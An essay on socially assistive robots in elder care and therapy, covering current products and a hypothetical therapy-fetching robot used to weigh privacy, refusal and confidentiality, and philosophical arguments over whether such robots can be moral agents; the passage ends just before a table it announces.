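# Moral agency, human values and trust in socially assistive robots

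## What socially assistive robots do and the questions they raise

A socially assistive robot helps a person reach a goal mainly through social interaction, not physical work. It talks, reminds, encourages, guides or keeps company. Most work with older people, patients in therapy or schoolchildren. Their forms include a doll, a lamp with a swivelling head and a wheeled machine about as tall as a seven-year-old. These robots can do little bodily harm, but they can press a person who has said no or pass on what they heard in a bedroom. Anyone who designs, buys or approves one therefore has moral as well as technical judgements to make.

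The name dates from 2005, when *Defining Socially Assistive Robotics*, by Feil-Seifer and Matarić, described the field as the overlap of assistive robotics and socially interactive robotics. Assistive robotics had largely meant machines that help people with disabilities through physical contact, such as wheelchairs, manipulator arms and devices that move a patient's limbs. Socially interactive robotics meant machines whose main task is the interaction itself. A socially assistive robot uses social interaction to help people, and that interaction has to lead to measurable progress in convalescence, rehabilitation or learning.

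Feil-Seifer and Matarić's main example was stroke recovery. Some robot arms move a patient's weak arm through its exercises, but in one of the most effective therapies the therapist never touches the patient, and only reminds and coaches them to keep using the affected limb. A robot could take over some of that coaching. They added that a robot that doesn't touch patients carries much less safety risk, which makes it easier to test and deploy. This is right about physical injury, but it leaves out the harm a robot can do through what it says.

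Other robots give physical help. *일상으로 들어오는 돌봄로봇…'2026 돌봄로봇 네트워크 포럼'* (이, 2026) describes a South Korean government programme whose care robots help with moving, bathing and getting about, as well as with communication. Some robots only offer company. The Conversation's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026), by two researchers at Cardiff University, mentions robotic pets on trial in care homes in West Berkshire, England. The line between companion robots and socially assistive robots is blurred because it depends on the robot's purpose, and the hardware may be identical. A robotic cat that someone strokes for pleasure is a companion, but the same cat fits the 2005 definition of a socially assistive robot if a nurse brings it to an agitated resident every afternoon and records whether the agitation eases.

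A tablet can also display a reminder, so the reason for using a robot that touches nothing is not obvious. Feil-Seifer and Matarić raised this question and pointed to people's tendency to attribute goals and intentions to even very simple things that move. They left open how much this tendency improves anyone's recovery. It matters morally either way, because a person who sees intentions in a machine may also confide in it or feel rude turning it down.

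### Robots in use in 2025 and 2026

ElliQ, a lamp-like robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, sits on a table beside a touch screen. Unlike a smart speaker, it starts conversations on its own. It greets its user, suggests stretching exercises and gives medication reminders. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) profiles Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, who has had one for about four years. He plays bingo and takes virtual trips with it, and likes that it remembers details about him, but he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while.

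New York State's Office for the Aging had placed roughly 750 of the about 900 units it acquired, according to Hoodline (2026). Washington State made the robot reimbursable under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, with no cap on the number of eligible users. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington* reports that participants in an earlier pilot there engaged with the robot 60 times a day on average, and that 95% reported less loneliness. The article gives neither the number of participants nor a comparison group, so these figures are evidence of heavy use but of little else. It also describes a newer function that makes the robot a monitoring device as well as a companion. The software looks for changes in the user's condition and can alert clinicians when an assessment seems advisable.

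In South Korea the best-known example is Hyodol, a soft doll modelled on a grandchild. It reminds its owner to eat and take medicine, sings, and tells her that it loves her. Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) quotes a line from its greeting to someone coming home, "I waited for you all day". The company's head, Kim Ji-hee, deliberately made the doll dependent on its user because many older Koreans feel empty once nobody needs them. Users agree beforehand that recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain may go to their welfare workers. The company counts about 14,500 dolls in use. However, *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026), in the daily Segye Ilbo, put the number at about 500 across 185 local governments. The counts may cover different things, since the company includes dolls in private hands and in nursing homes, but the gap is so wide that the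 larger number is best read as the company's claim.

Robin, a robot that acts like a little girl, gives emotional support in nursing homes and children's wards. Fortune (2025) reported that it was used in 30 health care facilities in four US states. It plays memory games with people who have dementia, and it once calmed a woman having a panic attack by playing Elvis Presley songs and videos of puppies. Euronews (2025) reported that Robin performs about 30% of its tasks autonomously. Most of the time, remote operators control it while clinical staff look on. Before attributing a decision to Robin, one therefore needs to know whether a person was controlling it.

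Since April 2026, a hospital in Milan has been testing Alter-Ego, a 1.2-metre-tall humanoid robot on two wheels, on a ward for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. It has hands and can fetch a bottle of water, so it is not purely a social robot, but its planned autonomous duties are mostly social. The University of Pisa, which developed it with the Italian Institute of Technology, lists these as welcoming and guiding patients, giving basic information and asking patients to rate their pain. The ward's nurses receive the pain score immediately, according to Dawn's *‘Alter-Ego’* (2026). In June an operator was still controlling the robot remotely, and the team planned to let it work autonomously from July, according to eNCA's *Meet Alter-Ego*.

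These products can do less than their marketing suggests. The Cardiff researchers in The Conversation say that the companion systems now on trial cannot help someone up after a fall, wash them or dress them, and that care technology works best for monitoring and prompting. Monitoring and prompting are also the activities in which privacy and pressure become an issue.

### The robot that fetches residents for therapy

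Suppose a nursing home wants a robot to bring residents to their therapy sessions. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, built an interview study around such a machine. Residents should arrive on time, and the staff should have less to do. The robot has six tasks:

1. It receives the assignment.
2. It finds the resident.
3. It reminds the resident of the appointment.
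4. It guides the resident to the therapy room.
5. It stays in contact with the resident on the way.
6. It hands the resident over at the door.

Almost a quarter of a century ago, Montemerlo, Pineau and colleagues (2002), in *Experiences with a Mobile Robotic Elderly Guide for the Elderly*, had a robot called Pearl escort people around an assisted living facility, a job that took up much of the nurses' time, and showed that it could guide residents autonomously. *Probabilistic control of human robot interaction* (Pineau, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2002) describes the three main parts of Pearl's software: a reminder system, a module that detected and tracked people, and a controller that chose the next action while allowing for uncertainty in the other modules' output. Within two years the team had deployed the robot more than six times in a care facility in Oakmont, Pennsylvania. Uncertainty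 about whether a resident has agreed to come with the robot is a moral problem as well as a technical one, but the software may handle it much like uncertainty about whether she has heard the reminder.

Mrs Huber, an invented resident, is 84 and has physiotherapy at ten. At twenty to ten the robot gets its assignment and drives to her room. The door is open, and she is sitting on the bed with one arm in her blouse. The robot greets her and reminds her of the appointment. She says she isn't going because she was dizzy in the night and has hardly slept, and she asks the robot not to tell the nurse.

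The robot has to point a camera at Mrs Huber to detect that she is half dressed, so it intrudes on her privacy before its software can respond considerately. It can then back into the corridor and speak from there, call a member of staff, or carry on as if nothing were wrong. Switching the camera off at every bedroom door would prevent the intrusion, but it would make it harder for the robot to find her, which is its second task.

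Robots that make requests also need a rule for what to do when someone refuses. In ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), a wheeled robot from a university pilot asks Brian Marquis, who has dementia, whether he would like to do his exercises. "Please answer yes or no," it adds, in his New Hampshire flat. The wording lets him say no, but someone has to decide whether a robot may ask again after a refusal, how often, and after how many minutes. If the robot that fetches Mrs Huber never asks again, it treats a passing mood as a considered decision, and she misses an hour of therapy that she may need to stay on her feet. If it asks ten times, she may get up just to be rid of it. A good nurse would look at her face and judge, but the robot will struggle to do so. The Cardiff researchers cite a review in which systems for detecting emotion from faces did worst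 on older faces, and anger and neutral expressions were among those detected least reliably.

The request for silence is the hardest of the three. If the robot reports the dizziness, it passes on something Mrs Huber said in confidence. If it doesn't, the nurse may learn of the problem only when she falls. Prior consent, like that given by Hyodol's users, would help, but it may not cover a remark that she later asks the robot to keep private. And if the nurse can read the robot's log, the robot cannot honestly promise silence. Such records may also outlast the person. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) reports on Clara Xie, a Canadian doctoral student who is asking older people what should happen to a companion robot, and the secrets stored in it, after its owner dies.

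Feil-Seifer and Matarić foresaw this general difficulty in 2005 and called it "serving many masters". The therapist wants a full timetable, the nurse wants to know about dizzy spells, and Mrs Huber wants to be left in peace. Even a simple robot can face these conflicting demands. If its programmers never considered what it should do at an open door, it will enter the room.

### Agents, patients, values and trust

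An agent, in the broad sense used in computing, acts on its surroundings and responds to them, with some independence from direct human control and some ability to choose an action that suits the situation. The fetching robot is clearly an agent in this sense. A moral agent can also act for moral reasons, and others can hold it responsible for what it does. An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes moral decisions, or that people describe as making them, and authors differ widely on how much the term implies.

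A moral patient, such as a newborn, is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not it is a moral agent. If Mrs Huber developed severe dementia, people might not hold her responsible for hitting a carer, but it would matter just as much whether the robot frightened her. Whether the robot can be at fault is likewise a separate question from whether anyone can wrong it.

Zhong and Schmiedel define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", a definition taken from earlier work on designing technology around values. Privacy, safety and calm are examples. A value tension arises when serving one value, or one person's values, compromises another, as when the nurse's concern for safety conflicts with Mrs Huber's wish for privacy. Autonomy is also a value in ethics, where it means people's ability to make their own decisions and act on them, but in robotics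 it means a machine's ability to run without an operator. Giving the robot more autonomy in the robotics sense can easily reduce Mrs Huber's autonomy in the ethical sense.

Reliance is acting on a robot's advice or help, whatever one feels about the robot. If Mrs Huber follows the robot because the corridors confuse her and nobody else is about, she relies on it, even if she dislikes it. Trust is her willingness to be vulnerable to what the robot does, for example by telling it about her dizziness. Zhong and Schmiedel gave their interviewees value cards that defined trust as being firmly convinced that a person or thing is reliable, which is a belief about performance. Some philosophers also require an expectation of good will, and therefore doubt that anyone can trust a robot. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the robot, and of the people and firms behind it, that make trust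 justified. People may place great trust in a charming robot even if its database leaks their personal information and it is therefore not very trustworthy.

### How much ethics is in the machine

Two schemes from machine ethics help to divide the wide range between a gadget with no moral side and a fully responsible person. In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, the philosopher Moor (2006) distinguished four kinds of ethical agent.

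An ethical impact agent is any technology whose use has ethical consequences. A digital watch that reminds its owner of appointments is one, because it helps prevent the small wrong of keeping people waiting. An implicit ethical agent has ethical precautions built into it. Examples include autopilots and cash machines, which must pay out the right amount. A slot machine designed to draw people into spending as much time and money as possible would be an implicit unethical agent. The comparison is uncomfortable for makers of companion robots who advertise the number of interactions per day.

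An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations as such and reasons about them. It has general principles or rules and adjusts them to fit different situations, as a chess program applies the aims and rules of chess to a position nobody foresaw. A full ethical agent can do this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. Human adults are the standard example. Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a popular restatement of the scheme, notes that a machine can belong to more than one category.

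Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the "weaker" of the four kinds of ethical agents are not agents at all. This is hard to deny for the watch, because any good it does depends on the person wearing it. The scheme is still useful for asking where the ethics is in a device.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who write on machine morality, place machines on two independent scales. These are autonomy, in the robotic sense, and ethical sensitivity, which is roughly how far a device responds to morally relevant features of a situation. A hammer has neither. A child safety lock has no autonomy but a little ethical sensitivity, which Wallach and Allen call operational morality because it comes entirely from the designer. They reserve "functional morality" for machines that can themselves assess moral challenges and respond to them. An autopilot flies the aircraft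 by itself but has almost no ethical sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, deals with moral questions but does nothing on its own.

The fetching robot's place in each scheme depends on its software. The last two rows below follow from the definitions, though readers could reasonably dispute them.

| Device | Kind of ethical agent | Autonomy | Ethical sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
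| Watch with appointment reminders | Impact | None | None |
| Child safety lock | Implicit | None | A little, all from the designer |
| Autopilot | Implicit | High | Very little |
| Fetching robot with fixed rules | Implicit | Fairly high | Some, for cases the designer foresaw |
| Fetching robot that weighs reasons | Explicit | Fairly high | More, including some unforeseen cases |

With fixed rules, the robot might stop at any open bedroom door, ask twice and then notify the nurse. It would treat Mrs Huber the same way whether she was dizzy, grieving or absorbed in a television programme. The version that weighs reasons would represent her refusal, the benefit of the therapy and the risk of a fall as separate considerations, and might decide differently on different mornings. Neither version is a full ethical agent, and the difference between implicit and explicit agents can be one of degree,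 since a long enough list of rules begins to look like reasoning.

Separate scales for autonomy and sensitivity are more useful to a buyer than a single ladder, because they expose a bad combination. A robot that can track a resident through the whole building, but treats her "no" only as an obstacle to getting her to the therapy room, has gained autonomy without sensitivity. The opposite combination deserves more attention than it gets. A robot could recognise a refusal or something said in confidence as a moral matter and hand it straight to a human. Such a robot would make few decisions itself, but it may be enough for many homes.

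The home that is thinking of buying the robot therefore has several judgements to make in order. It first needs to know whether the robot is a moral agent, so that it can tell whether the robot itself could ever be to blame. It can then settle which moral decisions the robot may take and which people answer for them. A robot that decides anything needs values to decide by, so someone has to find out what residents, nurses, therapists and relatives care about, and turn the answers into duties, rules or reasons that software can use. That is harder when a language model, not a programmer, writes the robot's sentences. Mrs Huber and the nurse should also be able to see which values the robot is serving. It only makes sense to ask whether they should trust the robot, and how anyone could measure whether they do, after all this has been settled.

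## Judging whether a robot is a moral agent

Suppose the robot asks Mrs Huber a fourth time, she gets up to make it stop, and she falls in the corridor. Her family will want to know who did wrong, and the robot can have done wrong only if it is a moral agent. Philosophers hold two main views on what makes something a moral agent. The functional view requires only the right behaviour or the right working organisation. The standard view also requires inner states such as intentions, understanding or consciousness. The two sides mostly agree about what today's machines can do, but they disagree about what "moral" adds to "agent" and, less openly, about what purpose the judgement serves.

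### Agency at a level of abstraction

The best-known functional test comes from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They hold that nobody can say whether something is an agent without first fixing a level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to take into account. A nurse who watches the robot in the corridor works at one level, and an engineer who reads its program works at another. At the chosen level, an agent has to meet three criteria:

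1. Interactivity: the agent and its surroundings act on each other.
2. Autonomy: it can change its own state without a prompt from outside.
3. Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. In ordinary terms, it learns from experience.

Floridi (2013) restates the theory at greater length in *The Ethics of Information* and applies the criteria to things seen through a video camera for 30 seconds. A pendulum is autonomous but neither interacts nor adapts, a postbox only interacts, and a person meets all three.

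On this theory, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. It doesn't need free will, mental states or the capacity to bear responsibility. Floridi counts any damage to, or impoverishment of, what exists as evil, but the test also works with an everyday notion of harm. He imagines watching two carers, H and W, on a hospital's security camera. Both record a patient's condition, change the room temperature on their own initiative and revise their procedures in the light of earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human being and the other is software. Floridi argues that a viewer who can't tell which is which has to count both as moral agents.

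Floridi explains why the level matters using a machine made of matchboxes, which Donald Michie described in 1961. The machine, Menace, plays noughts and crosses. It has 304 boxes, one for each position it can face, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads picked during the game. For each bead picked, the operator adds one more of the same colour after a draw and three more after a win. After enough games played this way, Menace stops losing.

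Someone who watches a single game sees Menace interact and act autonomously but not learn, so at that level it is not an agent. Over a whole tournament, an observer also sees its play improve, so at that level it is an agent. An observer who also looks into the boxes sees that the apparent learning is only a fixed rule changing the number of beads, so at that level Menace is again not an agent.

The fetching robot could learn in much the same way. Say it has three options when a resident refuses: ask again after five minutes, ask again after twenty, or call the nurse. For Mrs Huber, it starts with four tokens for each option and chooses by drawing one of the twelve at random. If she then goes to therapy, the software adds two tokens for the option it used, and if she doesn't, it removes one. In a month with six refusals, the five-minute option fails three times and the twenty-minute option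 works three times. The counts are now 1, 10 and 4. The chance that the robot asks again after five minutes has dropped from one in three to one in fifteen, and the chance that it asks again after twenty has doubled to two in three.

The nurse sees the robot react to Mrs Huber's answers and return after a wait although nobody has called it. She can't see it learn in a single morning, but over the month she notices that it has stopped pestering Mrs Huber. Since its conduct can also plainly do good or harm, it now counts as a moral agent. The engineer sees the token counts and the instruction to add two or take one away. That instruction has not changed since installation, so the robot has not adapted.

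| Observer | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Moral agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, one morning | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nurse, one month | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer with the code | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A nurse who judges a robot by watching it can easily be misled. If the manufacturer installs new software overnight, the robot behaves differently the next day, and to the nurse this looks just like learning. Remote operators control some robots, such as Robin, most of the time. The nurse may well detect a moral agent in such a robot, but that agent is the human operator.

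Floridi and Sanders add a threshold to separate good agents from evil ones. People choose a measurable quantity and a tolerance, and the agent is morally good as long as the quantity stays within the tolerance. One of Floridi's examples is a futuristic hospital thermostat, for which the quantity is the gap between patients' actual and desired well-being. For an email filter, it could be the percentage of messages sorted wrongly. The nursing home might measure the share of refusals after which the robot pressed the resident harder than the staff think right, and tolerate 2%. The robot would then be good with three such cases in 200 refusals (1.5%) and evil with six (3%), although "evil" is too strong a word for a badly set timer.

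Floridi states that human beings set the tolerance, and they also decide what to record. If nobody logs distress, the robot can upset Mrs Huber every morning and still count as good by this measure. The threshold is therefore useful for making a home state its standards, but the home alone makes the moral judgement.

### A verdict that depends on the observer

For Floridi, whether a robot is a moral agent depends on the level of abstraction at which people judge it, so the same robot can be a moral agent in the corridor and not in the workshop. This seems odd, but Floridi replies that people choose a level for a purpose and can be asked to justify their choice, and that a suitable level for judging moral agency must at least be one at which an ordinary human being qualifies. Floridi also warns that if tracing a robot's behaviour to its design were enough to disqualify it, neuroscience might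 one day provide grounds to disqualify every human.

The warning is effective against anyone who dismisses the robot because it "only follows its program", but it gives less support to the theory itself. Hardly anyone thinks the nurse would stop being a moral agent, at any level, once a scientist had mapped her brain completely, yet the matchbox reasoning implies that she would at the scientist's level. So either the common idea of moral agency is confused, or it doesn't depend on levels.

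The choice of level also causes practical problems. Floridi considers the level that hides the code appropriate for commercial software whose code the user can't read. A manufacturer could then make its robot a moral agent by keeping the code secret and undo this by publishing it. After Mrs Huber's fall, her family's lawyer also has good reason to examine the code, because it may show who could have prevented the fourth request. At the lawyer's level the robot is not an agent, so the test counts it as a moral agent in daily use but not during the inquiry.

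Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, replied to Floridi and Sanders that some levels of abstraction hide the people who make and run a computer system. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, used Floridi and Sanders's own method of levels against them, arguing that a machine whose table of rules cannot change is not a moral agent, and that designers keep a strong responsibility even for a machine that can rewrite its own table.

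### Accountable without being responsible

Floridi and Sanders separated accountability from responsibility to avoid shifting blame onto machines. An agent is accountable for something good or evil if it is the source of it. It is responsible only if it also had the right intentional states, so that praise or blame makes sense. In Floridi's example, a search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is accountable for a good deed, although the search was a game to the dog. Oedipus is accountable for his father's death, although he tried to avoid killing him. Parents also correct small children morally before the children are responsible for anything.

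In this vocabulary, the robot is accountable for pressing Mrs Huber, and the engineers are responsible for how they designed it. Floridi suggests monitoring and modifying the robot, moving it to a disconnected part of the network, or deleting it without a backup, and remarks that antivirus programs already treat infected files in nearly this way. A nursing home repairs or scraps a faulty lift without calling it a moral agent, so these measures give the home little reason to call a robot one.

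Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, rejects the separation. She argues that to identify someone as a moral agent is already to say that praise and blame are appropriate. She reads Floridi and Sanders as accusing their critics of confusing identifying a moral agent with evaluating it. In his book, Floridi considers that accusation but rejects it as a mistaken first impression. He argues that the critics' real error is a "juridical fallacy", the assumption that all moral assessment comes down to assigning responsibility.

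This disagreement is partly about what "accountable" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the concept of responsibility is intertwined with accountability and sometimes overlaps with it. In ordinary speech, an accountable person has to answer for what happened, which the robot can't do. If "accountable" only means "being the source", hardly anyone needs to deny that the robot is accountable for the fourth request. But Véliz points out that hurricanes also cause harm, without any agency. The functional view therefore depends on the claim that interactivity, autonomy and adaptability make a robot morally different from a storm, and don't just change how to prevent the damage.

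### The case for inner states

Deborah Johnson, who writes on the ethics of computing, argued in 2006 that computer systems are not moral agents because they have no intentions of their own. Her argument can take this form:

1. Behaviour is moral action only if the agent's own mental states cause it, including an intention to act.
2. A computer system has purposes, but they come from the people who design and use it.
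3. A purpose that comes from others in this way is not an intention of one's own.
4. Therefore a computer system performs no moral actions and is not a moral agent.

When the robot gets residents to therapy on time, it is carrying out the home's purpose. Johnson sees such machines as parts of human moral action, not as morally neutral, and wants to keep attention on the humans. The third premise is the most open to challenge, because a nurse's patience is her own even if she got it from her mother. To defend the premise, Johnson's side has to explain what the nurse has done with her upbringing that the robot can't do with its programming.

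Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from two capacities that philosophers generally require of moral agents. Someone whom another person has drugged into an uncontrollable rage has not freely chosen what he does, and someone who can't tell right from wrong is not a fit target for censure. The argument runs as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong.
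2. Free and rational choice involves deliberating on reasons. Knowing right from wrong involves understanding moral concepts and basic principles, noticing the facts that bring a principle into play, and applying it correctly in clear cases.
3. Deliberation and understanding presuppose consciousness.
4. Therefore a machine without consciousness is not a moral agent.

The second premise is demanding but fair. To apply a principle against intrusion, the robot would have to recognise that Mrs Huber is dressing when she has one arm in a blouse. The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Himma supports it by observing that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel such things as pride and shame. This is plausible, and it explains why scolding the robot would be silly. But it concerns what other people should do after the act, so it doesn't prove that a being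 without feelings could not have deliberated beforehand.

Véliz tries to supply the missing link. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary duplicate of a human being that behaves exactly like one and has no experience at all. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise, and would feel neither compassion nor guilt. Véliz takes algorithms and robots to be partial moral zombies, since they duplicate some human functions without feeling anything. She argues:

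1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and to answer for what it does.
2. A consideration is a reason for a being only if it matters to that being.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel, and a being with no experience of pain can't understand what it means to inflict it.
4. There isn't enough evidence to suggest that robots or algorithms feel anything.
5. Therefore they should not count as moral agents, however well they behave.

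Véliz's example for the second premise is a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. She says the strain on the person's arms is not a reason for the robot, because it has no desire to relieve the strain and no idea what aching arms feel like. It is carrying out an instruction. She makes the same point about self-government, using algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by searching for people in poor districts who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. These algorithms can't consider whether the work is decent or decide to stop doing it.

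Véliz examines eight meanings philosophers have given to "autonomy" and finds that only self-government and responsiveness to reasons bear on moral agency. Floridi and Sanders use the word to mean roughly the ability to move about without help, which even a tornado has. Véliz also concludes that Moor's explicit ethical agents, which reason about ethics, and his full ethical agents, which are also conscious, are one category. If she is right, the version of the fetching robot that weighs Mrs Huber's refusal against the risk of a fall is less of an advance than its makers think. Its values are what she calls "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight.

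A functionalist will ask what is missing if the robot always does the right thing. Véliz doubts that it would. She says a machine pursues substitutes for moral reasons, such as not making people cry, and so fails when a child needs a vaccination. The fetching robot might mistake a resident's raised voice for distress and leave them alone when they are only hard of hearing. This is a serious warning about machines that follow rules, but it doesn't depend on whether they have feelings, because a conscious being with a crude rulebook would make the same mistakes.

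Her second reply to the functionalist is that treating algorithms as moral agents lets the people behind them avoid responsibility. Anyone who approves robots should take this danger seriously, but it is only a reason to be careful about calling a robot a moral agent, not evidence about whether it is one.

### The argument from other minds

*Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (Tollon, 2019) argues against the standard view mainly on the grounds that nobody can observe someone else's inner states. Tollon grants that people who get angry with a smartphone think, on reflection, that it has malfunctioned, as Johnson and a co-author put it, rather than misbehaved. But requiring internal states for moral agency runs into the problem of other minds, since people treat each other as moral agents without having checked that anyone else is conscious. Tollon infers that moral agency needs a functional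 account, and that there is a strong case that some machines already are moral agents or soon will be. Floridi similarly argues that judging agents by their intentions presupposes privileged access to their minds, which is hard to guarantee in practice, so observers should rely on what they can observe.

The argument works against anyone who demands proof of consciousness from machines but not from other people. It doesn't show that consciousness is irrelevant, because a condition can be necessary even when it is hard to verify. A will, for example, is valid only if the testator was of sound mind, even if the witnesses have died. Véliz admits that she can't prove algorithms feel nothing, and adds that she can't prove it of rocks either. She goes by where the evidence points, and thinks a being might need a body much like a human one to feel.

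Behaviour is also weaker evidence of moral agency in a robot than in a neighbour. When the Hyodol doll tells an old woman that it waited for her all day, it is repeating a line that its makers wanted her to hear and included to help sell the doll. A neighbour who says the same thing may be lying, but nobody programmed her to say it.

Tollon also denies that a moral agent must be a moral patient, that is, something whose interests count morally. If that is right, showing that robots lack feelings, and so have no such interests, is not enough to show that they can't be moral agents.

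### Semler's robot without experience

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) accepts the standard view's requirement that a moral agent be able to act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions, rather than the less demanding three behavioural criteria. Semler then imagines a team that has to build such an agent as a robot and can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness, so there will be nothing it is like to be this robot. The robot can still have access consciousness, which means that the contents of its states are available to its memory and reasoning. Semler considers whether the robot could have each of four capacities.

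The first is action, as opposed to mere movement. On the usual theory, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that none of these needs to feel like anything. A woman who takes her passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting it. Some theories define mental states by what they do. On these theories, if one state of the fetching robot represents Mrs Huber as being in her room and another causes the robot to try to get her to therapy, the first could be a belief and the second a desire. This argument does not undermine Johnson's third premise, which concerns where an intention comes from and not how it feels.

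A toddler can act but is not a moral agent, because a moral agent also needs moral concepts. Having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately. Some morally relevant concepts, such as equality, have no particular feel. Pain is more difficult because it has one. Semler argues that people think about pain both from the inside and from the outside, and that they use the outside concept whenever someone else is hurting. A being that lacked only the knowledge of how pain feels could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough to work out one's obligations. The fetching robot would not need to have been dizzy to know that dizzy people fall and that Mrs Huber should sit down.

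The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares moral wrongness with colour. A blind woman with a device that identifies colours could draw many correct conclusions about red, but she would miss the links between colours and moods, which depend on how colours look. Rodogno thinks a being without moral emotions similarly misses part of what "wrong" means. Semler answers that it is implausible that the blind woman has no concept of red, and that she can learn that blue calms people and even find out why. Semler seems right about red, but the two sides disagree about whether wrongness is like red in this respect, and the analogy can't settle that question.

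A moral agent must also respond to moral reasons. At the open door, the robot must notice that Mrs Huber is half dressed and that this matters morally. It must treat the fact as a reason not to go in and be able to let it guide its decision, so that it would decide differently if she were lying on the floor. In Semler's view, none of these steps requires a feeling. Véliz objects that an agent has to feel the pull of a reason. Semler grants that people often do, and that it makes them quicker and better at noticing what is at stake. But they also decide coolly, or against the pull, and feelings such as fear and self-interest lead them astray. If someone made a long series of sensitive moral decisions and we learned that no feeling had influenced any of them, we would hardly conclude that she had ignored the reasons.

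Moral understanding requires more than responding to reasons, because a person with a good rulebook could do that without grasping why they are reasons. Semler adopts a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, all of which are forms of reasoning. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in her own words, infer the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, and do the same in a similar case.

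Critics reply that understanding also requires empathy, and they point to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and lack remorse. Véliz takes them as evidence that intelligence without moral emotion is not enough for moral agency. Semler distinguishes cognitive empathy, representing what another person feels, from affective empathy, feeling it too. The example is not decisive for either side, because psychopaths may be moral agents who are simply bad, or their failing may come from a poor ability to govern themselves by reasons rather than from a lack of affective empathy.

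Semler adds that personal experience teaches people less than they believe. Having been sad doesn't show anyone what depression is like, and nobody can imagine the pain of an octopus, yet people understand why it is wrong to hurt one. Véliz has a good answer, because she requires only some experience of pleasure and pain as a starting point, and everyone in Semler's examples has that. Semler concedes this, and also that the claim is partly speculative because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. Semler says that those who think moral understanding requires consciousness must still explain why a little experience of pain makes the rest of morality understandable when extensive knowledge about pain does not. This is a reasonable demand, but they can make a similar one of Semler, since all known moral agents are conscious.

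#### Motivation and "true" agency

Even a robot with all four capacities might not care about acting morally. Véliz follows Hume, who held that belief alone moves nobody to act morally and that some passion is also needed. Semler replies that the robot can have desires that move it to act, including the desire that other people be well. If moral action always needed the prospect of a good feeling, a form of psychological egoism would be true, and most philosophers reject that. Kantians hold that the moral law should move people independently of their feelings. Semler suggests that a being without experience might have fewer selfish desires than people do, because it would not enjoy satisfying them.

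Véliz and Semler both draw on Hume. Véliz uses his idea that passions are felt, while Semler uses the modern Humean theory that a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action. A robot has motives under Semler's theory but not if a real desire must be felt, so the argument about motivation adds little to the argument about desire.

Another objection is that the robot Semler describes is useful but isn't truly a moral agent. Semler replies that it fits the definition because it acts intentionally, takes moral considerations as reasons and understands them, so it can be a genuine source of moral action. Anyone who says that only conscious intentional actions count has to explain why, and may also have to exclude much of what people do without attending to it, such as many of the movements involved in driving.

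As for blame, Semler imagines a zombie that has hurt someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers compensation. It isn't obvious why the zombie should be excused because it can't feel the victim's hurt. Semler accepts that this won't convince philosophers such as P. F. Strawson, who put emotions at the centre of responsibility. For them, blame addresses a wrongdoer's capacity to feel guilt, which the zombie lacks.

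### The premises each side must defend

Floridi and Sanders must defend the premise that being an adaptable source of good or harm is enough for moral agency, even where blame makes no sense. Tollon has to show that moral agency cannot require anything that people can't verify in each other. Johnson must explain why a purpose given from outside never becomes one's own, without ruling out people whose purposes came from their upbringing. Himma's argument depends entirely on the claim that deliberation and understanding presuppose consciousness. Véliz and Semler are closest to the centre of the dispute. Véliz must defend the premise that a being that feels nothing cannot have reasons, and Semler the premise that knowing about suffering can serve every moral function that experiencing it serves in human beings.

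No experiment with today's robots could decide between Véliz and Semler, because no existing robot is close to the one Semler imagines. A buyer of a current robot doesn't need to know which of them is right. Floridi and Sanders do not hold machines responsible, Johnson, Himma and Véliz deny that they are moral agents, and Semler excludes cash machines and simple chatbots. Tollon goes furthest and expects future situations in which a machine is responsible and no human is. The fetching robot on sale now cannot be to blame for Mrs Huber's fall. Some philosophers would now drop the question of moral agency and turn to practice.

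### What the tests say of today's robots

The table applies the tests to three versions of the fetching robot. One has fixed rules, one uses tokens to adjust its waiting times, and one gets its sentences and some of its decisions from a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. The language model in this example doesn't change after delivery, but the robot keeps notes of earlier conversations and feeds them back into the model. Philosophers could dispute some of the verdicts.

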